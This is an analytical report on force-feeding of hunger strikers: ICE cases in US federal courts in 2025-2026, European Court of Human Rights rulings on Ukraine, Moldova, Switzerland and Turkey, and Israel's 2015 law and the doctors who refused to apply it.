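In the summer of 2026, the Guardian published an investigation into force-feeding during President Trump's second term. Its reporters found ten cases in federal court records in which ICE had asked to treat a hunger striker by force. Sources at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, then told the paper that more than ten orders had been granted. The paper kept counting requests into the autumn.

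| What the figure counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the Guardian found in court records | January 2025 to summer 2026 | 10 |
| People in those ten cases who certainly underwent the procedures | Same | 3 |
| People in those ten cases who probably did | Same | 2 |
| People in those ten cases who ate before staff could begin | Same | 5 |
| Orders for involuntary treatment, by the department's count | January 2025 to 4 August 2026 | 18 |
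| Requests, by the Guardian's later count | January 2025 to November 2026 | At least 21 |

News reports have confused these figures. The headline *Detectan 19 casos de alimentación forzosa para romper la huelga de hambre* (Europa Press, 2026) describes 19 authorisations as 19 cases of force-feeding. Wilkins wrote that six force-fed immigrants had no lawyer, but six is the number without a lawyer among all ten detainees, of whom at most five had undergone the procedures.

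The number of force-feedings since January 2025 is unknown. The department's 18 orders do not show how many people staff fed by tube, because "involuntary treatment" can also mean a drip, a blood test or a catheter, and a striker may start eating once a judge has signed the order. The ten cases are not all among the 18, because in at least two of them the strike ended before any judge had approved the feeding. Many of the court files are sealed, so there could also have been more requests than are known.

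The five people who gave in show that ICE can end a hunger strike with a court order it never carries out, as New York's prison system did with Leroy Dorsey. The striker avoids being force-fed, and the order may save his life, but he stops out of fear of the procedure while his complaint remains unanswered.

### An order after eight days

IBTimes UK's *ICE Reportedly Force-Fed Hunger-Striking Detainee for Months in Case Doctor Calls 'Torture'* follows one of the ten cases, that of an unnamed Afghan man, through the court records:

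1. On 11 September 2025 he stopped eating at the El Valle detention centre in south Texas.
2. Four days later ICE moved him to its Port Isabel centre, also in south Texas. He told staff through a translator that he was protesting over his immigration case and would continue until the government removed him from the United States.
3. On the eighth day of the strike, Judge Fernando Rodriguez Jr ordered ICE to force-feed him. The judge held no hearing and heard nothing from the man.
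4. The court later found that he could not afford a lawyer and assigned him legal help, but by then the feeding was well established.
5. After nearly three months of feeding, Shauna Kincheloe, a doctor at Port Isabel, told the court that it was still medically necessary. Staff were now feeding him twice a day.
6. In March 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case because it had "been resolved". He had apparently ended his strike.

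A healthy adult who drinks water is not close to death on the eighth day of a hunger strike. The man may have been ill or refusing fluids, and the sealed parts of the file might explain the urgency. Otherwise, the danger was still weeks away when the judge issued the order, and the judge had time to hear from him first.

Kincheloe described him as frail and said he had begun using a wheelchair. She also said he was not combative, yet a "use-of-force team" restrained him when he did not comply. Kate Sugarman, a family doctor in Washington who was not involved in his care, called the treatment torture. She accepted that an emergency can sometimes justify force-feeding, but not six months of it.

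The Afghan man's case is stranger because he was refusing food until the government removed him from the country. In May 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, dismissed another group of strikers by saying that they could go back to their own countries.

### Two cases that slowed down

In April 2026, ICE asked a court for permission to restrain and force-feed Andriy Shepitsen, a 46-year-old Ukrainian in a Florida detention centre. He had by then gone 44 days without food, according to MundoNow's *Huelgas de hambre en ICE* (2026). A doctor at the centre declared tube-feeding medically necessary. Shepitsen's lawyer, Katie Blankenship, said that he had severe bipolar disorder and had become suicidal after staff denied him his medication.

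Blankenship objected the same day. The court ordered an independent psychological and medical evaluation at a hospital, then dismissed the case five days later because Shepitsen had started eating. His strike lasted 68 days, and nobody force-fed him. If he was 44 days into the strike when a doctor swore that he needed the tube, and the 68-day figure is also right, he survived for more than three weeks after that without it. An opinion that feeding is necessary evidently does not always mean that it is necessary that day, though this doesn't prove the doctor wrong, since anyone 44 days into a fast is in danger.

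The evaluation served roughly the same purpose as the second opinion in the Tokyo declaration. Shepitsen was also the striker whose capacity there was most medical reason to doubt. He got an outside assessment, while a judge issued an order in the Afghan man's case without hearing from him, though he had no reported mental illness. Besides the lawyer, the cases differed in judge and state, and Shepitsen was much further into his fast. Still, his lawyer was the one who told the court about his illness and his missing medication.

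Judges, as well as lawyers, can slow a case down. A Saudi woman began fasting in Louisiana in June 2025, received hospital treatment for malnutrition and later fainted at a second centre. When ICE asked to force-feed her, the judge scheduled a hearing instead of granting the request at once. She ended her strike before the hearing, and more than a year later she was still in detention.

### Gabar Choli's eight months

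ICE force-fed Gabar Choli, a Kurdish film-maker and activist, for longer than anyone else in these cases. He stopped eating in March 2025 to protest against his detention and demand better conditions. Staff at Port Isabel force-fed him intermittently from May until January 2026, when ICE deported him to Canada, according to court documents described in La Opinión's *Investigación revela que ICE alimenta a la fuerza a detenidos* (2026). He never had a lawyer. Judge Rolando Olvera, who authorised the feeding, never met him, according to Common Dreams. The Guardian reported that Olvera refused his request for legal help and extended the order several times.

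Choli wrote to the judge that he was not suicidal and that a hunger strike was the only protest he had. ICE argued that his strike threatened his health and the security and good order of the centre, and accused him of trying to manipulate the immigration system. American prisons have won earlier cases with both the health and the security arguments. But Connecticut had to bring witnesses to support its claim about disorder, and William Coleman's lawyers could question them, while nobody questioned ICE's witnesses on Choli's behalf.

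The court documents show that staff force-fed him and for how long, but the details of the sessions come only from him. He said that guards held him down, that a nurse pushed the tube in so hard that it tore his nose, and that the experience broke him mentally. The Guardian could not confirm every detail because much of the file is sealed.

### Permission for surgery

In September 2026, Judge Andrew Hanen in Texas gave ICE permission to feed a Cuban hunger striker by percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy, a tube inserted through the abdomen into the stomach (Ramirez, 2026, *Judge Grants ICE Permission to Force-Feed Cuban on Hunger Strike*). The Guardian withheld the man's name because it could not reach him. ICE detained him on 22 July, and he stopped eating three days later. Hanen first approved force-feeding on 19 August, and staff at a private centre near Houston fed the man through a nasal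 tube that month. On 1 September ICE asked for more time, and Hanen extended the order to the middle of the month when he approved the gastrostomy.

In that operation, a doctor cuts through the abdomen and places a tube directly into the stomach, where it can stay until a surgeon removes it (Torff, 2026, *ICE Authorized to Perform Forced-Feeding Surgery on Cuban Detainee*). Hospitals use such tubes for patients who need long-term feeding, and one would spare a hunger striker repeated insertions through the nose. But the surgery leaves a wound in someone who refused it, and the tube would stay in even on days when he was willing to eat. The Guardian had found no earlier ICE case in which a judge allowed the surgery.

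There is no report that he had surgery. The department said that week that he had "resumed eating and drinking" and that staff were no longer force-feeding him. It did not say whether he had ended his strike or how often staff had force-fed him. It also listed his criminal convictions and a 2004 deportation order, which may explain why ICE was holding him but have no bearing on whether he could refuse surgery.

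Howard Andrews, the paralysed prisoner in California, had refused the same kind of feeding tube. California's Supreme Court heard arguments for both sides before ruling for him, but the Cuban man apparently had no lawyer.

### Luis Alejandro Cora Pérez

The department flatly denies force-feeding Luis Alejandro Cora Pérez, a 32-year-old Cuban asylum seeker. He stopped eating at a detention centre in California in August 2026 to protest against more than a year in detention, and said that his 14-year-old son in Cuba was going hungry without his support. By late October ICE was holding him at Port Isabel. On 30 October prosecutors urgently asked Judge Olvera for permission to feed, hydrate and restrain him, and Olvera granted it without hearing from him, according to Navarro's *Cuban Asylum Seeker Alleges ICE Forced Him to End Hunger Strike* (2026).

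Cora Pérez told the Guardian that six guards held him the next day while medical staff put a tube through his nose and gave him a clear liquid and then a milky one. He said he had not fought them, because he had seen how guards treated other detainees. He started drinking nutritional shakes the day after. On 12 November Olvera lifted the order at the department's request because the strike was over.

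The order, its date and its withdrawal are on record, but the evidence for the feeding itself is his own account. The department denied force-feeding him and said that ICE may treat a detainee against his will only when his life is in imminent danger, according to *Un cubano denuncia que el ICE lo alimentó por la fuerza*, a report by the Cuban news site 14ymedio. His decision to start drinking shakes is consistent with both accounts, since five earlier strikers had given in at the prospect of the tube alone. He probably took some nourishment during the strike, because few people could survive nearly three months on water alone. A log of what staff did on 31 October would settle the dispute, and ICE should have one because its standards require daily medical records.

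### The department's reasons and its denials

The department told the Guardian that ICE respects a detainee's right to refuse treatment where appropriate, and may ask a court for permission when there is a risk of death or permanent harm. Its sources described a higher threshold, saying that ICE intervenes only to prevent "imminent life-threatening harm or death". The detention standards set a lower one, allowing involuntary treatment when a striker's *health* is at risk. An order on day eight fits the standards better than it fits the department's public statements. ICE's arguments about order and manipulation in Choli's case had nothing to do with saving his life.

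Preserving life is still a serious reason for force-feeding, since some detainees could win their cases and go free. But many strikers complain about the medical care in detention. Uno TV cites a count by KFF, a health research organisation, of 46 deaths in ICE custody between January 2025 and March 2026, the highest figure in two decades. Treating the sick detainees who ask for care could be a first step in preventing deaths.

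Officials have also denied that strikes were taking place. In May 2026 hundreds of people at Delaney Hall, a private detention centre in New Jersey, joined a labour and hunger strike. The department said on social media that there was "NO HUNGER STRIKE", according to The Marshall Project (2026), and Mullin then said that a handful of people wanted their "ethnic" food. Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, took the strike more seriously. "We'll get a court order and force-feed," he told Fox News, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Homan proposes force-feeding ICE detainees on hunger strike* (2026). He said doctors would have to consider the strikers in extreme danger, but he spoke as though a judge's agreement were certain.

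By early December advocates were reporting more than 200 hunger strikers at six centres. ICE denied that most of these strikes were happening, according to HeadTopics' *Mass Hunger Strikes Reported at Six US ICE Detention Facilities*. At Delaney Hall about 80 people announced a second strike the day after seven detainees sued over conditions there, and the department replied by repeating its May statement word for word, according to Mother Jones' *A second hunger strike was just announced at Delaney Hall* (2026). The numbers come from organisers outside the centres and may be too high. But under its nine-meal rule, ICE can also deny a strike that is less than three days old or one in which people eat occasionally.

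### What a judge's approval adds

Requiring court approval is useful even when nobody speaks for the detainee. ICE has to give a doctor's reasons in writing to someone outside the agency. The orders can expire, as Hanen's did, and ICE must then return to court and explain why it still needs them. Journalists also found these cases through court records. Finding cases was much harder at Guantánamo, where force-feeding required only the camp commander's signature.

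But a judge who hears only from ICE cannot easily test what its doctor says. Someone has to ask whether the striker is competent, whether he would accept a supplement or a drip, how long it is safe to wait, and why guards must restrain a man who isn't fighting. At Guantánamo, Dhiab's lawyers raised questions of this kind, and although he lost in court, the camp let him go to his feedings in a wheelchair. Eunice Cho, an immigrants' rights lawyer who campaigns against force-feeding, compares the ICE orders to a "rubber stamp". That description does not fit the Saudi woman's judge, but it fits the Afghan man's case much better.

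Hunger strikes develop slowly, and ICE starts monitoring a striker after three days, so it normally has weeks to notify the court and find him a lawyer. The government's best argument for an ex parte order, that a dying person cannot wait for a hearing, therefore holds only in a true emergency. If ICE misjudges the timing, a judge can authorise a few days of treatment and hold a hearing before extending it. Florida's 2025 law sets a five-day limit for such a hearing.

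A lawyer would not stop most of these feedings. Coleman and Dorsey both had lawyers and lost. But a lawyer can realistically win time, an independent doctor and limits on how staff carry out the order. The added time can be enough for the striker and the custodian to settle, or for the striker to change his mind without being tube-fed.

ICE also strongly influences which court hears the request, because it decides where to hold people. Cora Pérez began his strike in California and Choli had been detained there too, but both came before Olvera in south Texas. At least five of the 21 requests concerned Port Isabel. No published evidence shows that ICE moved either man to get a more favourable judge, though a lawyer could have asked why it moved them.

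On 29 September 2026, five men stopped eating at El Valle, where the Afghan man's strike had begun a year earlier. *In a Texas ICE Camp, a Hunger Strike to Protest Indefinite Detention* (Villagran, 2026) reports that their only demand was to be moved outside the jurisdiction of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which had let the government detain immigrants indefinitely. One of them, an Iranian pastor named Alireza Fadaeieshkiki, said ICE had put him in solitary confinement for striking. He said the men ended the strike on the ninth day, after they began to pass blood in their urine. ICE responded that it brings hunger strikers three meals a day and that the men would stay in custody.

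## The European Court of Human Rights and the conditions for lawful force-feeding

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg lets states force-feed a competent hunger striker to save his life. But it has ruled against Ukraine twice and Moldova once for force-feeding prisoners without showing that their lives were in danger. In two of those cases it called the feeding torture. The Court hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, normally after national courts have rejected them. Its judgments bind those states, unlike the World Medical Association's declarations, but the judgments in these three cases came four to seven years after the feeding.

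### Two duties in conflict

Article 2 of the Convention obliges a state to protect the lives of people it detains. Article 3 forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. A state may breach Article 3 by force-feeding a hunger striker, or Article 2 by letting him die.

The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen complaints for the Court, considered this conflict in a German case in 1984. It accepted that force-feeding has degrading elements, but said the Convention itself did not resolve the conflict. German law resolved it by allowing doctors to force-feed a prisoner at risk of permanent injury, and requiring them to do so if his life was obviously in danger, once a judge had given permission.

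The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* (2005), turned this into a test with three conditions:

1. **Medical necessity.** The state must convincingly show that feeding was medically necessary, with the aim of saving the life of that particular detainee.
2. **Procedural safeguards.** Officials must have followed the proper procedure for deciding to force-feed him.
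3. **Manner of feeding.** The feeding must not be severe enough to count as ill-treatment. Judges consider how long it lasted, its physical and mental effects, and sometimes the prisoner's age, sex and health.

The Court does not require the striker's consent. It took the wording on medical necessity from *Herczegfalvy v. Austria* (1992), which concerned a psychiatric patient whose doctors thought him incapable of deciding for himself. It then applied the same wording to prisoners who "consciously" refuse food, without explaining why the rule should extend to people who can decide for themselves.

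### Nevmerzhitsky and the missing report

Yevgen Nevmerzhitsky, a bank manager in Kyiv, was in custody on fraud and currency charges when he stopped eating on 13 April 1998. He drank only water. Staff tested his urine for acetone a week later and began force-feeding him on 23 April. He paused the hunger strike in July and resumed it in October.

Acetone is a ketone, so the acetone test confirmed that he was fasting, but it did not show that he was dying. A 1992 Ukrainian decree allowed force-feeding only as a last resort, after a medical commission had reported in writing that the detainee's decline threatened his life and the head of the institution had decided to feed him. The government gave the Court neither the commission's report nor the written decision. It also maintained that he had been healthy enough for detention and questioning, which undercut its claim that he had needed feeding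 to survive.

Ukraine therefore failed on both medical necessity and procedure. The two sides disagreed about how Nevmerzhitsky had been fed. He said that convicted prisoners had fed him five times a week from a bucket while he was handcuffed to a chair or a heating appliance, and a cellmate supported much of this. The government said that medical staff had done it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled without needing to resolve this dispute. It assumed that staff had followed the decree, which provided for handcuffs, a device to hold the mouth open and a rubber tube, and held that using this equipment on a man who resisted, without any proven medical need, was torture.

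The Court therefore judges the manner of feeding partly by the reason for it. Using certain equipment to feed a prisoner amounts to torture when nobody has shown a medical need, but using the same equipment might be lawful when he is close to death, even though it hurts him just as much.

### Ciorap and the evidence of punishment

Tudor Ciorap worked for a Moldovan organisation that gave detainees legal help before he was detained on fraud charges. In August 2001 he began a hunger strike over alleged violations of his and his family's rights. After two weeks in which no prosecutor came to see him, he cut his wrists and set fire to himself. Staff force-fed him seven times between 24 August and 10 September.

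In *Case of Ciorap v. Moldova* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights found that Moldova had met none of the three conditions. It found no evidence that anyone had tested Ciorap before the first feeding. The duty doctor's note that day recorded 800 millilitres of milk and 50 grams of sugar but gave no reason for the feeding, although the law required one. On several of the days when staff force-fed him, the doctor described his health as "satisfactory" or "relatively satisfactory". The prison also sent him to court hearings on 4 and 13 September. He fasted for another 24 days after the last feeding, and it seems nobody thought he needed to be force-fed again.

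The prison's past conduct suggested that it had a motive other than protecting Ciorap's life. In 1994 and 1995 it had repeatedly punished his hunger strikes with solitary confinement, which would have made no sense if staff had thought the strikes were endangering his life. The Court accepted his claim that the feeding was meant to discourage him from protesting.

Ciorap said that guards pulled his hair and stepped on his feet until the pain made him open his mouth, then fixed it open with a metal device and pulled his tongue out of his mouth with tongs. A nurse testified that handcuffs were mandatory even for a prisoner who didn't resist. Ciorap had asked for a drip instead and offered to have his family supply it, but apparently received no answer. The judges counted this against Moldova because officials had not even considered a less intrusive method. Moldova had banned the force-feeding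 of detainees in 2003, before the ruling.

Ciorap's case also shows why assessments of capacity need protection from the custodian's influence. The government cited a psychiatric diagnosis to justify the restraints, but the prison psychiatrist who examined Ciorap during the strike had found him fully aware of what he was doing. The psychiatrist testified that he had been pressured to certify Ciorap as mentally ill, which he refused to do.

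### A hearing is not enough

Unlike most of the people in the ICE cases, Andriy Yakovlyev had a hearing and a lawyer before staff force-fed him. He and at least nine other prisoners stopped eating on 22 January 2018 at Zamkova prison in Ukraine, where a monitoring visit had found some cells colder than 11°C. When two doctors examined him a week later, he weighed 60 kilograms, two less than at the start. One doctor concluded that his life was in obvious danger, but the other later told the judge that Yakovlyev didn't need to go to hospital.

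The judge ordered force-feeding on 31 January, and staff fed Yakovlyev daily from 1 to 5 February. He ended his strike the next day. In *Case of Yakovlyev v. Ukraine* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that the state had not proved that force-feeding was medically necessary. The doctors had not explained why he would be close to death nine days into his fast, when he was well enough to argue his case in person.

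The Court faulted the force-feeding order despite the hearing, because the judge had not properly answered Yakovlyev's objections or looked for another way to protect his health. Ukraine had also repealed its rules on force-feeding without replacing them, which left the method up to prison staff. The medical file recorded only that a doctor had been present while they fed him through a tube. The government had no better record, so the Court accepted Yakovlyev's account of handcuffs, choking and pain.

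The Court added that the state should have investigated why the men were protesting and given them a meaningful response. Prisoners had made credible complaints about Zamkova for years, but the only response in January 2018 was force-feeding. This duty goes beyond establishing whether a striker is near death, because a government may be able to end the danger without feeding anyone by addressing the complaints, for example by repairing the heating. The Court awarded Yakovlyev €12,000.

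The European Court of Human Rights has applied similar reasoning to other forced treatment. In *Spivak v. Ukraine* (2025), it ruled against Ukraine over a patient's prolonged daily doses of antipsychotic medication in a psychiatric institution, partly because nobody had proved that he needed them and he had no procedural safeguards.

### Rappaz and the doctor who refused

Bernard Rappaz, a Swiss hemp farmer, began a sentence of five years and eight months on 20 March 2010 and went on hunger strike. He wanted cannabis legalised and thought his sentence too harsh. The authorities in the canton of Valais released him for 15 days in May because of his health, and he resumed the strike when he returned to prison. In June he moved to a hospital in Geneva, where he left written instructions refusing a tube or drip. He started eating again when a judge placed him under house arrest while the Federal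 Court, Switzerland's highest, considered his request for release.

The Swiss Federal Court rejected his request on 26 August, reasoning that the state did not have to interrupt his sentence because doctors could force-feed him. In *Leigh v Gladstone*, by contrast, feeding had become necessary because the Home Secretary ruled out release.

Rappaz went back to prison and stopped eating again. He was in the Geneva hospital by late October, when his condition became alarming. Swissinfo (2010) reported that Swiss medical associations objected to the Federal Court's view that doctors had to force-feed a prisoner when the authorities ordered it. The hospital had said it would follow Rappaz's wishes, but on 3 November the official responsible for security in the canton told the hospital to protect his health, by force-feeding if necessary, according to Swissinfo's *Hospital told to force feed cannabis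 farmer*.

The doctor treating Rappaz refused to force-feed him. The cantonal court then ordered the doctor personally to start or face criminal prosecution, and he appealed. On 15 December a judge in Strasbourg declined to order Rappaz's release and asked him to stop his strike while the case was pending. Rappaz stopped on 24 December. Nobody had force-fed him, and the Federal Court closed the doctor's appeal without deciding it, as the European Court of Human Rights' press release *The continued detention of a prisoner on hunger strike and a decision* (2013) records.

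Rappaz complained to the Court mainly about the refusal to release him. A majority of the judges declared the complaint inadmissible in March 2013. They held that the authorities had recognised the danger, moved him to hospital and kept him under medical supervision, and had therefore met their duty under Article 2. Although nobody had carried out the feeding order, the judges also assessed it under Article 3. They thought it medically justified, because his health had become alarming and a qualified team would have fed him in a hospital. They also found that the Swiss courts had heard both sides and given reasons, and that nothing suggested the feeding would have been cruel.

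The finding of medical necessity is weaker than it appears. Rappaz survived for seven weeks after the order without being force-fed. He may still have been in danger in early November, since doctors cannot predict the day of death, but the Court examined the urgency less closely than it later did for Yakovlyev.

The sources also differ on why the doctors refused. *Rappaz v. Switzerland (dec.)* (2013), a summary from the European Court of Human Rights, describes their objections as purely ethical. But Expatica's *Swiss feud over jailed hunger strikers fate* reports that the hospital also cited medical grounds, because Rappaz was so weak. If the hospital thought refeeding was too dangerous for him, its objection bore on medical necessity, and the judges should have addressed it.

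The Court also treated the threat to prosecute the doctor as evidence that Switzerland was serious about protecting life. Under the 2017 version of the Declaration of Malta, it would be unjustifiable for a doctor even to help give an order to force-feed.

### Turkey's death fasts

Turkish prisoners staged two mass hunger strikes that they called death fasts. In the 1996 strike, 12 prisoners died before negotiators reached a settlement. The second began in October 2000 in protest against new "F-type" prisons, which would replace large dormitories with units for two or three people, where prisoners feared isolation and abuse. That strike continued, with changing participants, until the government eased the isolation in January 2007.

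On 19 December 2000 Turkish security forces entered about 20 prisons in an operation called "Back to life", and around 30 prisoners died. Four prisoners and a gendarme were killed at Çanakkale prison, according to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Hunger strikes in detention* (2023). The Court later ruled that the force used on the women who complained about that raid had not been disproportionate, but that Turkey had investigated too slowly. The strikers' supporters count more than 100 deaths between 2000 and 2007. Their total is much higher than the number of prisoners who starved because it includes people who died in the raids and relatives who fasted outside prison.

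The health ministry told doctors that no rule could limit the right to life, and that they should start complete intravenous feeding as soon as a striker's organs began to deteriorate. The Turkish Medical Association opposed feeding competent strikers against their will, as the Tokyo and Malta declarations do. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee took no position on force-feeding itself, but had "considerable reservations" about a government imposing a particular treatment on doctors, according to a report quoted in the *Nevmerzhitsky* judgment. In April 2001, ministry officials told the committee they knew of no force-feeding of conscious prisoners, only of artificial feeding after prisoners had lost consciousness.

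In cases from this strike, the European Court of Human Rights accepted both respecting a prisoner's refusal of treatment and overriding it. One prisoner died in 2001 after clearly refusing treatment. In *Horoz v. Turkey* (2009), the Court held that the authorities had not violated his right to life by respecting that refusal. Another prisoner, Özgül, began his fast in June 2001. Doctors respected his refusal until 15 March 2002, when his condition worsened and they treated him against his will. The Court rejected his complaint in 2007 because the doctors had acted to prevent irreversible damage and had not used restraints.

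Many survivors had Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome, brain damage caused by a lack of thiamine. Turkey released some of them by suspending their sentences on medical grounds, then sought to return them to prison. The Court received 53 related cases, and in September 2004 its judges travelled to Turkey with a panel of medical experts to examine the applicants. The Court found that Turkey had violated Article 3 by returning Tekin Yıldız to prison for eight months although his condition had not improved. The 53 cases are not a reliable count of survivors with brain damage, because several applicants did not attend the examination and the experts found no disorder that made another applicant, Sinan Eren, unfit for prison.

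The judgments also do not show how many survivors were injured by feeding without thiamine. The judges were deciding who was fit for prison, and a diagnosis of Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome does not show whether thiamine ran out during the fast or after someone gave the striker sugar. Özgül's case gives a partial answer for one man. Forensic doctors diagnosed him before the forced treatment of March 2002, so that treatment cannot have caused the original damage and came too late to prevent it.

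### Where the Court and the Association disagree

The Court and the World Medical Association agree on much of what should happen before anyone considers force-feeding. In *Yakovlyev*, the Court repeated its earlier view that prison doctors must explain the dangers, check that the decision is voluntary and ask the striker every day whether he wants to continue. The two bodies disagree about what should happen when a competent striker still refuses food after these steps and is close to death.

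| Situation | European Court | World Medical Association |
|---|---|---|
| A competent striker refuses, and nobody has shown danger to life | Force-feeding violates Article 3 and may be torture | Forbidden |
| A competent striker refuses, and his life is in danger | The state may force-feed him if it meets the three conditions | Forbidden |
| Staff use restraints to feed him | Depends on severity and medical need | Always inhuman and degrading |
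| The state respects his refusal and he dies | No violation if it managed the situation properly | The doctor acted ethically |

A government can therefore order a force-feeding that the Court would allow but that any doctor following the Malta declaration would have to refuse, as in Rappaz's case.

The Court has good reasons for its position. A prison controls a striker's surroundings and may have caused the grievance, so it shouldn't escape responsibility by pointing to his refusal to eat. The Court also supervises countries with very different laws, from Germany's duty to feed to England's respect for a competent refusal, and a minimum standard gives prisoners some protection in all of them. The Court has used its test to expose false claims of medical necessity, while the Association has no comparable power over a state that ignores its declarations.

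But the Court's decisions weaken the argument from Article 2. In *Horoz*, and again in 2021 in the case of two Turkish hunger strikers, Ünsal and Timtik, it held that states do not violate the right to life by accepting a clear refusal, provided they handle the strike properly. A government can therefore comply with Article 2 without force-feeding a competent striker. Force-feeding him is a choice that the Convention allows, and it needs a better justification than a conflict between two unavoidable duties. The Association's position is more consistent here because it gives weight to the striker's informed refusal, the one fact missing from the Court's conditions.

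The Association's rule also has a drawback, since a striker may die over a demand he would have abandoned a week later. Its precautions reduce that risk but cannot eliminate it.

### If the state simply waits

Critics can object that requiring medical necessity doesn't really limit force-feeding, because anyone who persists with a total fast will eventually be close to death. A government can therefore meet the requirement by waiting.

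For a determined striker on water alone, this is largely right. The Court's test delays force-feeding until his life is in danger but does not prevent it after that. The delay still matters, since most strikers stop before then. Ciorap and Yakovlyev both ended their strikes without reaching that point, at least on the evidence their governments produced. The danger also can't be judged by how long a strike has lasted. The Court's factsheet describes a Georgian detainee who was on hunger strike for 115 days without obvious danger to his life, presumably because he was taking some nourishment. The delay also gives officials time to settle the grievance or offer a drip, and the Court has said they should consider both.

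However, by the time a striker is ill enough to meet the Court's conditions for force-feeding, his risk of refeeding syndrome has grown and he may already have brain damage, as Özgül did. Judges need to know whether he is likely to survive being fed, as well as whether starvation will kill him.

Even a successful feeding may have to be repeated. The Moldovan and Ukrainian rules told staff to stop once a prisoner's health improved, which left him free to fast until he was in danger again. The Association would let a determined striker die rather than put him through repeated interventions. In the cases of Nevmerzhitsky and Yakovlyev, the Court did not have to decide whether a state should let a striker die, because neither man argued that it should have left him to starve.

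## Israel's 2015 force-feeding law and the doctors who refused to apply it

In July 2015 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law that lets a judge permit doctors to force-feed a prisoner on hunger strike. Israel is not a party to the European Convention, but a government lawyer told its Supreme Court that the law had adopted the European Court's case law. The Israeli Medical Association told doctors not to take part, and there is no reliable report of a doctor force-feeding anyone under the law.

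### Strikes against detention without trial

Palestinian prisoners in Israeli custody have held hunger strikes since 1968, according to *Force-feeding under International Law and Medical Standards* (2015), a factsheet by the Palestinian prisoners' rights group Addameer. They have protested against solitary confinement, poor medical care and the denial of family visits. Many of the later strikers were administrative detainees, whom Israel holds without charge or trial, usually on the basis of secret intelligence. Like the men at Guantánamo, they have no sentence to finish, but the authorities can free any of them by cancelling a detention order.

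The Palestinian human rights group Al Mezan reported in *Forced-feeding resulted in the death of 3 prisoners on hunger strike* (2015) that three prisoners had died after forced feeding in past decades. They probably include the two people in the Middle East who, according to Reyes, died from liquid food in the windpipe. When other groups raised such deaths in court, the judges noted that the groups had not documented them. The Knesset's lawyers replied that past deaths would not show that forced treatment cannot save lives.

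After a mass hunger strike in 2012, the government set up a task force to draft the law. In guidelines issued that year, the Health Ministry said a striker's life might be at risk after 26 to 30 days, even on a partial fast. In April 2014 administrative detainees began another mass strike, and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ordered officials to speed up the bill, according to a letter that the Johannes Wier Foundation and other groups sent to the World Medical Association. The bill stalled that summer. *New bill on force feeding prisoners poses medical dilemma for Israel's doctors*, a 2015 report in the BMJ, attributes the delay to the medical association's opposition. The cabinet revived the bill in June 2015, and the Knesset passed it by 46 votes to 40.

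Before 2015, Israeli law already allowed doctors to treat some competent patients against their will. Under the Patient Rights Law of 1996, a hospital ethics committee can authorise treatment for a patient in grave danger if the treatment is expected to help significantly and there are reasonable grounds to think he will consent afterwards. A committee can expect later consent from someone who is frightened of an amputation, but hardly from a hunger striker who has said for weeks that he doesn't want to be fed. The government therefore complained that doctors usually stepped in only after a striker had lost consciousness.

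### The procedure

Israel's Supreme Court sets out the new procedure in *Israel Medical Association v. Israel Knesset* (2016):

1. **Medical opinion.** A doctor who is treating the prisoner, or recently did, states that without specified treatment there is a real possibility of a risk to his life, or of severe and irreversible disability, within a short time.
2. **Application.** The head of the Prison Service, with the Attorney General's consent, applies to the president of a district court or the deputy president. By then somebody must have made a "significant effort" to win the prisoner's agreement and told him about the application.
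3. **Ethics committee.** The hospital's committee hears the prisoner and gives the court its medical opinion. Its members are a senior lawyer, two specialist doctors, a nurse, a social worker or psychologist, and a member of the public or the clergy. The judge can go ahead without the opinion in an emergency.
4. **Hearing.** The judge hears the prisoner or his lawyer, at the hospital if necessary. A prisoner without a lawyer gets a public defender. The judge may close the hearing, and may look at security evidence that the prisoner and his lawyer never see.
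5. **Medical and personal factors.** The judge weighs the prisoner's physical and mental condition, the benefits and risks of the treatment and its alternatives, how invasive it is, and his reasons for striking.
6. **Security.** If the state presents evidence of danger to human life or serious harm to national security, the judge must consider that too.
7. **Permission.** The judge may permit particular treatments. The prisoner can appeal to the Supreme Court, which must hear the case within 48 hours.
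8. **Treatment.** Medical staff try once more to persuade him. They may then give the minimum treatment necessary, with a doctor present, and guards may use reasonable force if the staff ask for it. He cannot sue the staff or the hospital for treating him by force.
9. **Refusal by staff.** Doctors and nurses may decline. The judge can permit treatment but cannot order it.

The Afghan man whom ICE force-fed in Texas had almost none of these protections. However, the Israeli law requires only a real possibility of a risk, while the European Court requires convincing proof that feeding is necessary to save a life. A doctor who relied on the Health Ministry's guidelines could certify such a possibility after about four weeks, although the bill's explanatory notes put the real risk of death at 55 to 75 days of total fasting. According to the medical association, the prisoner also has no right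 to submit a competing medical opinion, and the judge has no power to appoint another expert.

### The association's instruction and Mohammed Allan

The Israeli Medical Association had adopted the main parts of the Malta declaration in 2005, along with a rule that doctors must not take part in force-feeding. Before the law passed, it held a conference with others responsible for treating hunger strikers, because dozens of them were in Israeli hospitals in June 2014. The association equates forced feeding with torture and says that every physician has the right to refuse. When the law passed, its chairman, Leonid Eidelman, went further and said the association would "order doctors to act solely according to the rules of ethics", according to DW, a German broadcaster. A doctor who force-fed a striker would risk disciplinary proceedings before the association's ethics board.

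The law's first test came within days, in the case of Mohammed Allan, an administrative detainee who had been on hunger strike since June. Israel accused him of planning attacks for Islamic Jihad, an armed group. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Hunger strikes and the issue of artificial nutrition*, he had also been convicted earlier of recruiting a suicide bomber. Doctors at Soroka hospital in Beersheba would not treat him against his will, and the authorities moved him to Barzilai hospital in Ashkelon. He lost consciousness there in mid-August, and doctors gave him emergency treatment under the older law.

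Israel proposed deporting Allan on day 64 of his hunger strike, according to +972 Magazine, an Israeli news site. On 19 August, after hearing that his mental faculties were deteriorating, the Supreme Court suspended his detention. It reasoned that a man in his condition was no longer dangerous. Allan agreed to take nutrients and later turned out to have no permanent brain damage.

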